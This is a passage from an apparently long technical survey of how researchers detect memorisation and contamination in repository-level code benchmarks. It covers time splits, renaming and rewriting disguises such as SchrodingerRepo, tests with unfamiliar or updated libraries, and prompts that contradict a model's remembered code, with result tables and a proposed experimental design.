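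*InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on competitive programming problems, but its method could hide one. Each point on its curves averages all the problems released after a given year. If a model passed 60% of problems from each year up to 2023 and 40% from 2024 and 2025, with equal numbers of problems per year, the averages for problems from 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 onwards would be 52%, 50%, 47% and 40%, making a sudden 20-point drop look gradual.

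Outside programming, *Test of Time* (2025) compared two models with different cutoffs from each of four model families, on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months. It found no drop in performance after the cutoffs. A benchmark can therefore have been in a model's training data even if the model shows no such drop.

### Old code in new repositories

A new repository can contain old code, as the matches between EvoCodeBench and StarCoder's older training data showed. Companies sometimes publish software they have used internally for years. People can also paste old code into a new repository by hand, and excluding forks, which GitHub labels as copies, doesn't remove it.

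*BenchChecker* (2026) looked for this problem in RepoBench, the line-completion benchmark. It tested three models on 580 repositories created between October and December 2023, almost entirely after the models' stated cutoffs. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 repositories showed signs of memorisation at a significance level of 0.05. The paper rounds this to 15%, though the counts are 12% to 14%. A well-calibrated test at that level would flag about 29 repositories by chance, so about 40 to 50 more were flagged than expected. The paper attributes this to new repositories reusing older code, structure and documentation.

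Even new code mostly calls familiar libraries and follows familiar patterns. In another RealClassEval experiment, Rahman and colleagues added two similar older classes from other projects to the prompt for each unseen class. With partial documentation, this raised the average score by 4.25 points. A model that has learned such patterns in training has some of the same advantage on new code. A time split can't measure that advantage because it applies to code from both before and after the cutoff.

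For a stricter split, researchers can date each function by the commit that introduced it and search older public code for close matches. They need to look for more than exact copies because a new function with a new name can still be a standard solution to an old problem.

### When a time split expires

A split works only for models whose training ended before the new code appeared. The last column of the table gives the latest training cutoff for which every repository in the set is new.

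| Benchmark | Repositories created | Latest suitable cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| MRG-Bench | After January 2023 | January 2023 |
| EvoCodeBench | October 2023 to March 2024 | September 2023 |
| RealBench | December 2024 to May 2025 | November 2024 |
| ReCUBE | After January 2025 | January 2025 |
| RealClassEval, unseen half | After March 2025 | March 2025 |

Li, Gao and Zhang chose MRG-Bench's 2023 start date to limit what models knew about the projects, but the models they tested included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. *Test of Time* gives both models' cutoffs as October 2023, so they could have trained on repositories from most of that year.

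All five sets are now too old for the newest models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated training cutoffs as late as June 2026, including those of Anthropic's current models. As of December 2026, that leaves about five months of new code. Such a short window is a serious problem when filters are strict. Only 22 of the 1,000 repositories considered for MRG-Bench passed its filters, and small benchmarks give imprecise scores.

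The training cutoff can be uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek or Qwen in the sources it examined. Other developers give separate dates for a model's initial training and for post-training, the later stage that shapes its behaviour. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the initial data ends in September 2025, but the post-training data runs to May 2026. Splitting repositories at the earlier date could count eight months of possible training material as unseen.

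Li and colleagues planned to update EvoCodeBench regularly, for example every six months, so that it wouldn't expire. By April 2025, when two updates would have been due, they had posted only the March 2024 version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *RealBench*, published in July 2026 with several of the same authors, still lists EvoCodeBench as 275 tasks from March 2024. The automatic pipeline evidently didn't lead to regular releases.

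### Refreshed and private benchmarks

Two bug-fixing benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, both collect new tasks automatically, so researchers can score each model only on tasks newer than its training cutoff. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) cites both for their work on fresh tasks and contamination. SWE-rebench has also provided new tasks as a control for experiments that disguise older repositories.

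Refreshing a benchmark makes scores harder to compare over time. Li and colleagues warn that results from different versions of EvoCodeBench are not comparable because the tasks change. If a new model scores lower on this month's tasks than an old model did on last year's, the newer tasks may be harder. Running both models on both sets would show whether they are.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that tasks stop being new once a benchmark releases them, and that a model's developer may have had private access to code before it became public. It describes an evaluation system that records whether each task is older than the model's cutoff and warns when scores on the older and newer tasks differ by more than five points. That threshold is too low for a small benchmark, because with 200 tasks in each group and a true pass rate of 30% in both, chance alone would produce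 a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

Private repositories don't have to be newer than a model's training cutoff, as long as their owners keep the code out of training data. SWE-bench Pro combines public tasks with held-out repositories and private code from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic found signs of recall in Pro in 2026, which shows that public tasks alone aren't enough to rule out memorisation.

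A lower score on private code still wouldn't measure memorisation by itself. Company code may be larger, less well documented or more dependent on internal systems than public code, so public and private repositories need the same matching as old and new ones. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for faulty tests, which is a concern given the broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. A company choosing a model may care less about the difference between public and private scores than about the private score itself, particularly if the tasks come from its own code.

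## Renaming and rewriting the repository

A time split compares different tasks, and the newer ones may be harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the task and changing how the code looks. They rename functions, reorder or rewrite code, check that the program still does the same thing, and run the model again. These semantics-preserving edits make it harder for a model to recognise a project by its names and layout, but still leave it a working program to read. A lower score after the edits may therefore be a sign that the model relied on memory. However, the edits may also have removed information that any reader would have used, and the two effects are hard to separate.

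### SchrodingerRepo's four levels

Chen and colleagues disguised SWE-bench Verified with a tool called SchrodingerRepo, which changes each bug-fixing task at four levels.

| Level | What changes | How much of the task it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reworded issue | The phrasing and order of the bug report | The whole report |
| 2. Renaming | File paths, modules and the project's own names | The whole repository |
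| 3. Reordering | The order of functions and classes within a file | Files that the developers' fix changed |
| 4. Rewriting | The way the code does its job | Code that the developers' fix changed |

A program collects the names in the repository, except those that belong to Python or outside libraries. It splits them into words and replaces each word with the same substitute throughout the repository. In Django, for example, `Query` might become `Ledger` and `Set` become `Suite`, which turns the class `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`. A random seed determines the replacements, so the program can produce new names for every run, and a future model can't have learned them.

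The mapping is reversible, and the renaming doesn't change the files on disk. A translator sits between the agent and the repository. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet` and replaces the original names in the results with the invented ones. The official tests can then run on the agent's fix in the original repository.

Reordering and rewriting do change the files. Python runs a file from top to bottom, so a class has to come after any class it builds on. The tool works out these constraints and picks a random order that satisfies them. A model rewrites the code near the bug without fixing it. Chen and colleagues keep a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that passed before still pass and the tests that expose the bug still fail. A second model checks the reworded issues for missing details, and an engineer reviews the result.

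Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and judged that both versions gave the information needed to fix the bug. These checks show that the disguised task is still the same, but they don't show that someone new to the project would find both versions equally easy.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues gave each model a simple command-line agent with a limit of 250 actions per task and averaged the results over three random disguises. The table shows pass@1 for each level alone and for all four together.

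| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four | Actions per task, original to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 20 to 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 11 to 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 46 to 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | 42.3% | 51 to 92 |

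Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage in the staged-disclosure study.

Renaming caused the largest drop for all three models that were tested at every level. It alone lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than half of GPT-5.4 mini's total drop and nearly all of the other two models' drops. Rewording the issue made no difference to the GPT models, so they evidently didn't depend on its exact wording. Reordering and rewriting had small effects, but they changed only the files or code that needed fixing, while renaming changed the whole repository. The results therefore don't show that names matter more than layout in general.

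The disguise also made the agents take 62% to 116% more actions and read about two and a half to three and a half times as many tokens. For GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek, over 80% of the extra actions were exploration, which includes listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments. Exploration may take up most of an ordinary run too, so this percentage alone doesn't show that it became a larger share of the agents' actions.

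In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions in the disguised repository, compared with 37 in the original. The bug was that Django overwrote a method called `get_FOO_display()` that users had defined themselves. In the original repository, the agent searched for the method under `django/db/models/` and soon found the faulty line. In the disguised version, where that folder was named `storage_engine/object_models/`, the agent listed the project's files, searched the tests and set up a small reproduction of the bug before it submitted the same fix. The limit was 250 actions, so some failures in the disguised repositories may come from agents that ran out of actions.

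On SWE-QA, a question-answering benchmark, renaming also mattered most. Chen and colleagues used 144 questions about three repositories. GPT-5.4 mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 66.40 with renaming alone and to 65.71 with all four levels. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42.

### What a name tells an honest reader

The main objection to this method is that invented names remove useful information as well as familiar cues. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that a `QuerySet` holds the results of a database query, but the invented name `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Some of SchrodingerRepo's replacements keep the meaning, such as `storage_engine` for `db`, but a misleading name would hinder even a model that had never seen Django.

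Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, compared the effects of neutral and misleading names. They gave four models the opening lines of HumanEval functions, without the descriptions, and asked for the rest. Neutral placeholders such as `var0` changed pass@1 by between −4.3 and +3.2 points, while names borrowed from an unrelated program lowered it by 11 to 29 points. A large drop after renaming can therefore come from misleading new names, even if the model can still recall memorised code.

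Names also matter less when the surrounding code makes the answer clear. In another of Shen and colleagues' experiments, models had to infer a variable's type from code that made it clear, and renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points in either direction. An agent in a large repository, however, uses names to decide which files to open before it has read them. The information in names should therefore help most during exploration, which accounted for most of the extra actions in SchrodingerRepo.

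Surrounding code only partly makes up for the loss of meaningful names. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of classes, methods and fields in 51 recent Java projects with meaningless ones and asked models to recover the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recovered 9.86% exactly from a single method, 15.77% when also given the rest of the class, and 16.42% when given the methods that directly called the target or that the target called. Exact matching is strict, since it counts `getResource` as wrong when the original was `getURL`. Some of the projects may also have been in DeepSeek's training data.

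More context didn't always help. When Queyrut and colleagues asked DeepSeek to identify replaced names, showing it the whole class instead of the method alone lowered its F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, by 16 to 20 points. Letting the model choose what to inspect raised the score to between 87% and 92%, higher than with the method alone. An agent that explores a disguised repository may perform better than a model given a fixed block of renamed code.

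Edits that preserve a program's behaviour can also be designed to make a task harder. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) routed imports through chains of four extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs still passed their validation tests, which check behaviour but not the difficulty of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, the average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. The drop is larger than any in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but a model with no memory of the projects would also have found the edited tasks harder.

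### The control with 110 newer issues

GPT-5.4 mini passed 17.27% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model, both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder to solve.

A score of 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the repositories lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score from 46.8% to 35.6%, a loss of 24% of its passes. Losing the same proportion of 19 passes would mean four or five fewer tasks solved.

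Whether the control could detect such a small loss depends on how many results changed between the two runs. Chen and colleagues report only the totals, so the 19 tasks that passed may differ between runs. If five tasks changed from pass to fail and five from fail to pass, the standard error of the difference would be √10, or about 3.2 tasks. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about six tasks either side of zero. That would rule out a drop of 12 tasks (11.2 points), but not a proportional drop of four or five. With that much variation, a control would need about 420 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the proportional drop. If hardly any results changed, the existing control would be much more convincing.

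The control also tested only one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the few tasks it solved may be ones where names matter little because the issue points almost directly to the faulty code. The set also includes issues from long-established projects, whose names the model may know well. If familiar names help a model fix bugs, hiding them should have hurt performance on those tasks too.

The agents' effort is better evidence than the pass rate because all 110 tasks contribute to it. The disguise raised GPT-5.4 mini's actions by 8% and its input tokens by 22% on the newer tasks, compared with 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. If the invented names had only removed information about what the code does, the increases should have been more similar. Chen and colleagues also found that the extra effort on the newer tasks was greater in widely used, older repositories. Familiarity with the projects therefore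 probably explains much of the extra exploration on SWE-bench Verified, but it is still unknown how much of the drop in pass rate it explains.

The drop could overstate memory's contribution, since worse names may cause part of it, or understate it, since a model might still recognise a famous project from its library calls and logic.

### Outdated answers as a sign of memory

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that suggest a model is relying on memory. In their main task, models predicted a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in its code. The researchers replaced the names in four ways in 37 complex classes from ClassEval and 96 solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows pass@1 on the contest programs.

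| Model | Original names | Placeholders (`var1`) | Look-alike strings of characters | Terms from other fields | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues take these drops as a sign that names help models retrieve memorised code and outputs, but most of the drop from look-alike names probably comes from the difficulty of telling similar strings apart. All four methods remove the original names, so they should all disrupt that kind of recall. Yet misleading names lowered scores by only 0.6 to 5.5 points, compared with 7.5 to 23.8 for look-alike names.

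The memorisation check by Le and colleagues gives clearer evidence. For each program, GPT-4o wrote new inputs whose correct output differed from the published one. They excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, and counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input. On the contest programs with original names, GPT-4o did so 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick nine times. With look-alike names, each did so five times. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so twice and Llama 4 Maverick three times.

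The old output is a more specific sign of memory than a lower score. A model that lacks information or is confused by the names will make more mistakes, but it has no particular reason to give the published answer to a different question. The fall after renaming suggests that familiar names had triggered the recall. However, the counts are small, and DeepSeek-V3 never gave an old output on the contest programs. A reasoning error could also produce the old output by coincidence if the new input was very similar.

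The same paper supports the objection that names carry real information about the code. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise whole ClassEval classes, its score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the original names. On contest programs, where most names are one or two letters long, it fell from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o evidently used the ClassEval names to work out what the code was for, which a model also needs to know when it writes a missing function.

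### Renaming applied to function generation

Researchers have used renaming in code generation since at least 2022. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) changed keywords in exercises for the public libraries pandas and NumPy to create exercises for invented libraries. In the 2023 version, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*, `pandas` became `monkey` and `isnull` became `ifnull`. This tests how a model handles unfamiliar names for library functions, but not whether it can work in a repository.

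Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Unseen Horizons*, came closer to repository-level generation. They collected 1,354 functions from five projects written in C, including the database Redis, and supplied relevant code from each project along with some distractors. They then renamed everything consistently in the description, the context and the target function. The new names mostly kept the meaning of the old ones, as when `addReplyNull` in Redis became `appendResponseNull`.

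Renaming lowered the average pass@5 of four models from 21.1% to 15.8% when each project has equal weight, and from about 19.3% to 16.9% when projects are weighted by their number of functions. The models lost about half of their passes on the two smallest projects, which have 167 functions between them, while pass@5 on Redis, which supplied half of all the functions, fell only from 14.3% to 13.9%.

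The results don't show that the models had memorised the solutions. All the functions had changed between May and December 2023, after the training data for GPT-3.5 and one version of GPT-4 ended. Those two models lost 4.1 and 5.8 points. The two that may have trained on the changed functions, a later GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, lost 8.1 and 3.5 points, which is only slightly more on average. All four models could still have known the projects' names and earlier versions of the functions.

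Zhang and colleagues also restructured 450 of the functions by replacing their calls to other functions with the code of those functions. The pass rate on these 450 fell from 18.4% to 6.9% when restructuring was combined with renaming. But the model then had to write more code using lower-level functions, so the drop is partly due to the task being harder.

*CodeMorph* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined up to 26 kinds of edit on code from StarCoder's training data. A single edit had little effect, and StarCoder still completed 94.3% of the test cases correctly. Combined edits lowered completion accuracy by an average of 24.67%. Some of the edits add loops that never run or functions that nothing calls, which would distract any reader. Since StarCoder had trained on the code, the experiment can't show whether accuracy would have fallen as much on unseen code.

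### A proposed design

None of these function-generation experiments varies the names, the supplied context and the age of the repository together. The proposed design below varies all three. It uses functions with dependencies, half from old public repositories and half from repositories newer than the model's training cutoff. Each function appears with three sets of names, and the model writes it once with repository context and once without.

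| Names | Example from `_cleanup_cache` | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `_get_cache_dir` | Nothing |
| Close synonyms | `_find_store_path` | The familiar spelling |
| Placeholders | `func_17` | The familiar spelling and the meaning |

The drop from synonyms to placeholders estimates how much the meaning of the names is worth. The drop from original names to synonyms includes any loss of memory, but also the cost of slightly worse names. The newer repositories provide an estimate of that cost. If O is the pass rate with original names and S the pass rate with synonyms,

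$$\text{effect of memory} \approx (O_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{old}}) - (O_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

If synonyms lower the score by ten points on old repositories and by four on new ones, about six points can be attributed to memory, assuming the synonyms are equally good in both groups.

Comparing the runs with and without context would also test whether the surrounding code triggers recall, which an ordinary ablation can't do. If memory has an effect only in the runs with context, the surrounding code probably triggers it.

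Researchers could also count how often the model uses an original name that appears nowhere in the prompt. If every file calls the helper `_find_store_path` but the model writes the original name, `_get_cache_dir`, that name came from memory or a guess. The newer repositories would show how often guesses succeed. Like the outdated outputs in Le and colleagues' check, this mistake wouldn't result from unhelpful replacement names alone.

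The renaming has to cover the description, comments and error messages, or the model will still see the original names. It must not change names that the program builds or looks up at run time, or keys in configuration files. Before testing a model, researchers should rename the developers' solution in the same way, translate it back and confirm that it passes. Using several random sets of synonyms would keep the result from depending on one unlucky choice. Changing what a helper does, rather than its name, would be a separate test.

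## Common, rare, changed and unseen APIs

A model can pass a repository-level task without any information about the repository if the function mostly calls popular public libraries. Time splits and renaming don't remove this advantage, because new and renamed repositories still call those libraries. Researchers measure it by comparing how models perform on libraries that are common in their training data with how they perform on libraries that are rare, new or different from the versions in that data.

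### How valid calls fall with frequency

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that each need one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt has the import lines, some variables and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the function call.

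Jain and colleagues estimated how often each function appeared in models' training data by counting definitions and calls with the same name in relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. They tested each generated call against a stub, an empty function that takes the same arguments as the real one, and counted the call as valid if its arguments fit. The table shows the share of valid calls, with task counts calculated from the published percentages.

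| Occurrences in The Stack v2 | Tasks | GPT-4o | DeepSeekCoder-33B | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 or more | 205 | 93.66% | 90.24% | 88.78% |
| 11 to 100 | 150 | 78.67% | 70.00% | 57.33% |
| 10 or fewer | 267 | 38.58% | 34.83% | 24.72% |

GPT-4o beats StarCoder2-15B by only five percentage points on common functions, but it scores 55 points lower on rare functions than on common ones. The libraries a benchmark uses can therefore affect scores more than the choice of model. The frequency counts are rough, since unrelated functions can share a name and OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's training data. StarCoder2 did train on The Stack v2, and its scores fall even more steeply from common to rare functions.

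Documentation helped mainly by supplying the arguments. Without documentation, StarCoder2-3B made valid calls in 41.80% of all tasks. Including the right function's name in the prompt raised this to 52.73%, and adding a list of its arguments raised it to 86.82%, nearly as high as with the full documentation (88.75%).

These results assume that the search always finds the right function. When it found the right one only half the time, StarCoder2-3B's valid calls to common functions fell from 84.39% to 67.32%. The search had to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid doing harm. Even a poor search improved calls to rare functions, because the model had little correct knowledge of them to lose. One remedy is to look up documentation only if the model's first attempt calls a function that doesn't exist.

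If adding retrieved code lowers a model's score in an ablation, the model may have been completing common functions correctly from memory until irrelevant code led it to make errors.

### Newer models and current libraries

In 2026, models still write outdated calls to libraries that change quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) compared direct prompting with a system that retrieves current documentation, compiles the code and asks the model to correct mistakes. They used 300 tasks based on five frameworks for building language-model applications, including LangChain and AutoGen. The table shows the number of errors GPT-5 made.

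| Type of error | Direct prompting | With documentation and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated library code | 49 | 31 |
| Wrong import path | 35 | 31 |
| Missing import | 29 | 22 |
| Invented library code | 28 | 11 |
| Unused import | 27 | 9 |
| Total | 168 | 104 |

Deprecated code is code that a library's developers have replaced or plan to remove. Many wrong import paths are outdated too. In a separate example, GPT-5.2 imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although LangChain's developers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. Deprecated code and wrong paths together fell by 26%, while invented code fell by 61%. This suggests that outdated knowledge is harder to correct than guesses.

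GPT-5's success rate rose from 81% to 85%, but success meant that the code compiled and met the library's requirements, not that it passed tests of what the program does. In a test with DeepSeek-V3, documentation was the most important part of the system, and removing it raised errors from 114 to 177.

Models' knowledge of popular libraries goes beyond how to call them. On *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, models without access to the repositories scored 0.56 to 0.68 on questions about well-known Python libraries.

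Memory can also determine which parts of a supplied library a model looks at. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 242 programming problems in four languages. The agents passed 85.4% of tests with an established library, such as Rust's command-line library clap, and 86.4% with no library. The researchers had made every problem solvable without a library, so the similar pass rates are unsurprising. The library did make the agents' programs simpler.

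One of the agents, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, searched the library for function names it already expected to find, so it missed features it didn't recall. With a minimal prompt, it never opened the library in 24% of runs, and it never saw 36% of the library names in the reference solutions. With a prompt that told it to read the documentation, the share it never saw fell to 5%. Giving a model a whole repository therefore doesn't ensure it will find the code it needs, particularly if the names are unfamiliar.

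### Libraries chosen to be unfamiliar

Private libraries would be the best test of unfamiliar code, but outside researchers rarely have access to them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, used recently released public libraries instead. They looked for actively maintained libraries that models were unlikely to know, with usable documentation and enough functions to combine in realistic tasks.

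NdonnxEval has 169 tasks for ndonnx, a library that works with arrays of numbers, and NumbaEval has 187 tasks for numba-cuda, a library that runs Python code on Nvidia's graphics chips. Both libraries first appeared in June 2024, and the tests used versions from December 2025 and February 2026. Five programmers wrote most of the material by hand. Tasks require an average of 4.56 library functions in NdonnxEval and 6.73 in NumbaEval.

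Each model attempted the tasks without documentation and then with the exact specification of every required function. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table shows pass@1 from both papers, and the last two rows are from *Learning from Execution*.

| Model | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, specifications | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, specifications |
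|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86% | 30.36% | 8.13% | 13.10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.36% | 38.05% | 10.59% | 17.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.37% | 52.60% | 16.04% | 24.97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.26% | 51.48% | 52.94% | 53.48% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.91% | 56.21% | 52.41% | 56.68% |

Even with the exact specifications, every model failed more than 43% of the tasks on each benchmark. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, so current frontier models probably fail less often.

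The specifications hardly helped the two larger models on NumbaEval. Li and colleagues found that many of its tasks contain strong hints about CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which let larger models rely on general CUDA knowledge. The numba-cuda library is also less new than its release date suggests, because it continues the CUDA part of Numba, an older public library. NdonnxEval is therefore the better test of unfamiliar code.

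Zhang and colleagues found that some passing solutions re-implemented the new library's functions in ordinary Python instead of calling them. A pass rate above zero without documentation therefore doesn't show that a model knew the library.

### Finding a function and using it correctly

A model can fail to find the right function, or find it and misuse it. Giving the model the specifications removes the first problem, so the remaining failures come from misuse. Zhang and colleagues also examined the library calls made by the three smaller models, and the table shows averages across those models.

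| Measure | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, specifications | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions that the code called | 21.12% | 46.87% | 26.05% | 52.56% |
| Calls to functions that don't exist | 26.27% | 1.58% | 8.28% | 2.38% |
| Calls with invalid arguments | 5.11% | 2.56% | 1.04% | 2.60% |

With the specifications, models almost stopped inventing functions but still did not call about half of the required ones. Like DIR, the first measure can penalise a valid alternative. However, the failed programs do contain real misuse. In one, DeepSeek-Coder passed raw input to `ndonnx.multiply` without converting it to the library's array type, although the prompt included the conversion function. In another, it called `ndonnx.where` with one argument instead of three.

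Li and colleagues group such failures into three levels: misuse of one function, a mismatch between one function's output and another's input, and a wrong overall method. In an example of the first, a program called `len(x)` on an ndonnx array and used `ndx.average`, a function that does not exist. NumPy, Python's standard array library, supports `len` on its own arrays and has an `average` function, so the model may have applied NumPy usage to a library that looks similar.

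In practice, models also have to find the functions they need. Three retrieval methods found only 19% to 23% of the required functions for NdonnxEval and 4% to 10% for NumbaEval. Better retrieval would help, but the results with perfect specifications show that it wouldn't be enough.

Training a model on a library can help more than putting the library's documentation in the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' method, PriCoder, each model generates thousands of practice problems and solutions from a library's specifications. These are filtered by running tests, and the model is fine-tuned on those that remain. On NdonnxEval, PriCoder raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 from 20.36% to 48.17% without documentation in the prompt. Adding specifications to the prompt without PriCoder training gave 38.05%, and combining the two gave 55.44%.

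This 28-point gain suggests how much familiarity with a library can add. The same training lowered DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score from 71.89% to 65.79%, so better general programming doesn't explain the gain. The gain may differ in size for libraries included in a model's ordinary training, because PriCoder's practice problems concentrate on a single library.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

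If a prompt and a model's memory agree, a correct call doesn't show which one the model used. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, created disagreements in three steps:

1. Give the model a programming exercise, q, and record its answer, y. This answer represents what the model knows from training, whether or not it is correct.
2. Use a template to write a statement, c′, that contradicts y. If the answer calls `sorted`, for example, the statement might be that the latest version of Python no longer has that function.
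3. Give the model c′ and q together. If the new answer still calls the function, it counts as following memory. If it doesn't, it counts as following the context.

In a variant, the statement also names a replacement that works identically, such as `new_sorted`. The new answer then counts as following the context only if it uses the replacement and not the original function. Answers that use both functions or neither go into separate categories. A third kind of statement removes an operator, such as `+`.

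The table shows the results for three Llama 3 models, with correct and incorrect programs combined.

| Statement in the prompt | 1B, memory | 1B, context | 3B, memory | 3B, context | 8B, memory | 8B, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 94.9% | 5.1% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| Function replaced | 83.3% | 1.9% | 75.8% | 9.4% | 52.2% | 25.7% |
| Operator removed | 94.7% | 5.3% | 91.9% | 8.1% | 89.4% | 10.6% |

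Naming a replacement led the 8B model to follow the context more often, but the extra attempts failed, so correct answers that followed the context stayed at 14.13% of all answers. Bae and colleagues suggest that naming a replacement can make models less successful, but they base this on a drop in the share of context-following answers that were correct, and that share falls whenever extra attempts fail.

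The statements are false, and some are implausible. A model that keeps using `+` after reading that Python has removed it may be making a sensible judgement. An answer could also omit a function by chance and be counted as following the context.

Bae and colleagues ran a similar test with factual questions, and the results suggest that well-known facts are harder to override. When a plain statement named the wrong capital for a country, the 8B model still answered with the memorised capital 99.08% of the time. When the statement named the wrong winner of an Olympic event, the model answered with the memorised winner only 9.31% of the time. Python's built-in functions are probably more like capitals than Olympic results, since they appear constantly in training data.

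### Real updates, documentation and reasoning

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, used real changes, which avoids the problem of false statements. They collected 270 updates to popular Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, all from versions released after December 2023. The updates include 45 deprecated functions with recommended replacements, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. The 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of CodeLlama, had training cutoffs before these releases.

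Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the updated function. A judge model decided whether each program at least partly adopted the update, and the researchers ran those that did. The table shows averages across models and types of update. The last row is calculated from the results for each model.

| Material in the prompt | Programs that adopted the update | Share of those programs that ran |
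|---|---|---|
| Description of the update | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.1% | 73.9% |

The second column excludes programs that ignored the update. If these count as failures, about 34% of all programs succeeded when given only the description and 58% when given the documentation. Running without an error is also a weaker standard than passing tests.

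Reasoning prompts raised the share of code that ran by 7.5 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the self-check, which told the model to find and correct outdated functions, invented arguments and invalid Python. Asking the model to reason before writing added less than two points. The self-check probably corrected ordinary mistakes as well as outdated code, since 47.9% of the remaining failures were unrelated to the update.

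Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, 87.14% of programs adopted the change and 58.19% of those ran. These updates often alter a single parameter, so most of what a model learned about the function in training is still correct and the change is easy to miss.

Models can also call an old function instead of a new one that resembles it. Given the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

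Even so, clear cases of memory overriding the prompt were rare. With all the help in the last row of the table, 195 of 2,970 programs did not reflect the update. Of these, about 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new, together about 2% of all programs. The true share may be higher, because some wrong or missing parameters could also come from memory. The measured share is still far below the 82.6% that Bae and colleagues found for removed functions with their largest model. Ashik and colleagues explicitly asked for the updated function in their prompts and documented how to use it, which probably explains much of the difference.

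Bae and colleagues record each model's original answer, while Ashik and colleagues infer what each model knows from its training cutoff. For the 97 new functions, the models may have no remembered answer for the prompt to contradict.

### A worked example with a changed parameter

The same method could test a repository's own functions. Suppose that a model trained on the project that contains `_cleanup_cache`, where the helper `_get_cache_dir()` takes no arguments. Researchers change the helper so that it requires a `scope`, which can be `"user"` or `"shared"`. They update the rest of the project and its tests to match, then ask the model to write a `_cleanup_cache` that cleans the shared cache. It might write either of these calls:

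```python
_get_cache_dir()                  # the version in training
_get_cache_dir(scope="shared")    # the version in the prompt
```

The first call fails because it lacks a required argument. The second is strong evidence that the model used the supplied code, since the argument didn't exist in the version it trained on. Suppose that a model using the prompt writes the second call 90% of the time, and one relying on memory writes it by luck 3% of the time. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

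$$\frac{P(\text{new call} \mid \text{uses the prompt})}{P(\text{new call} \mid \text{relies on memory})} = \frac{0.90}{0.03} = 30$$

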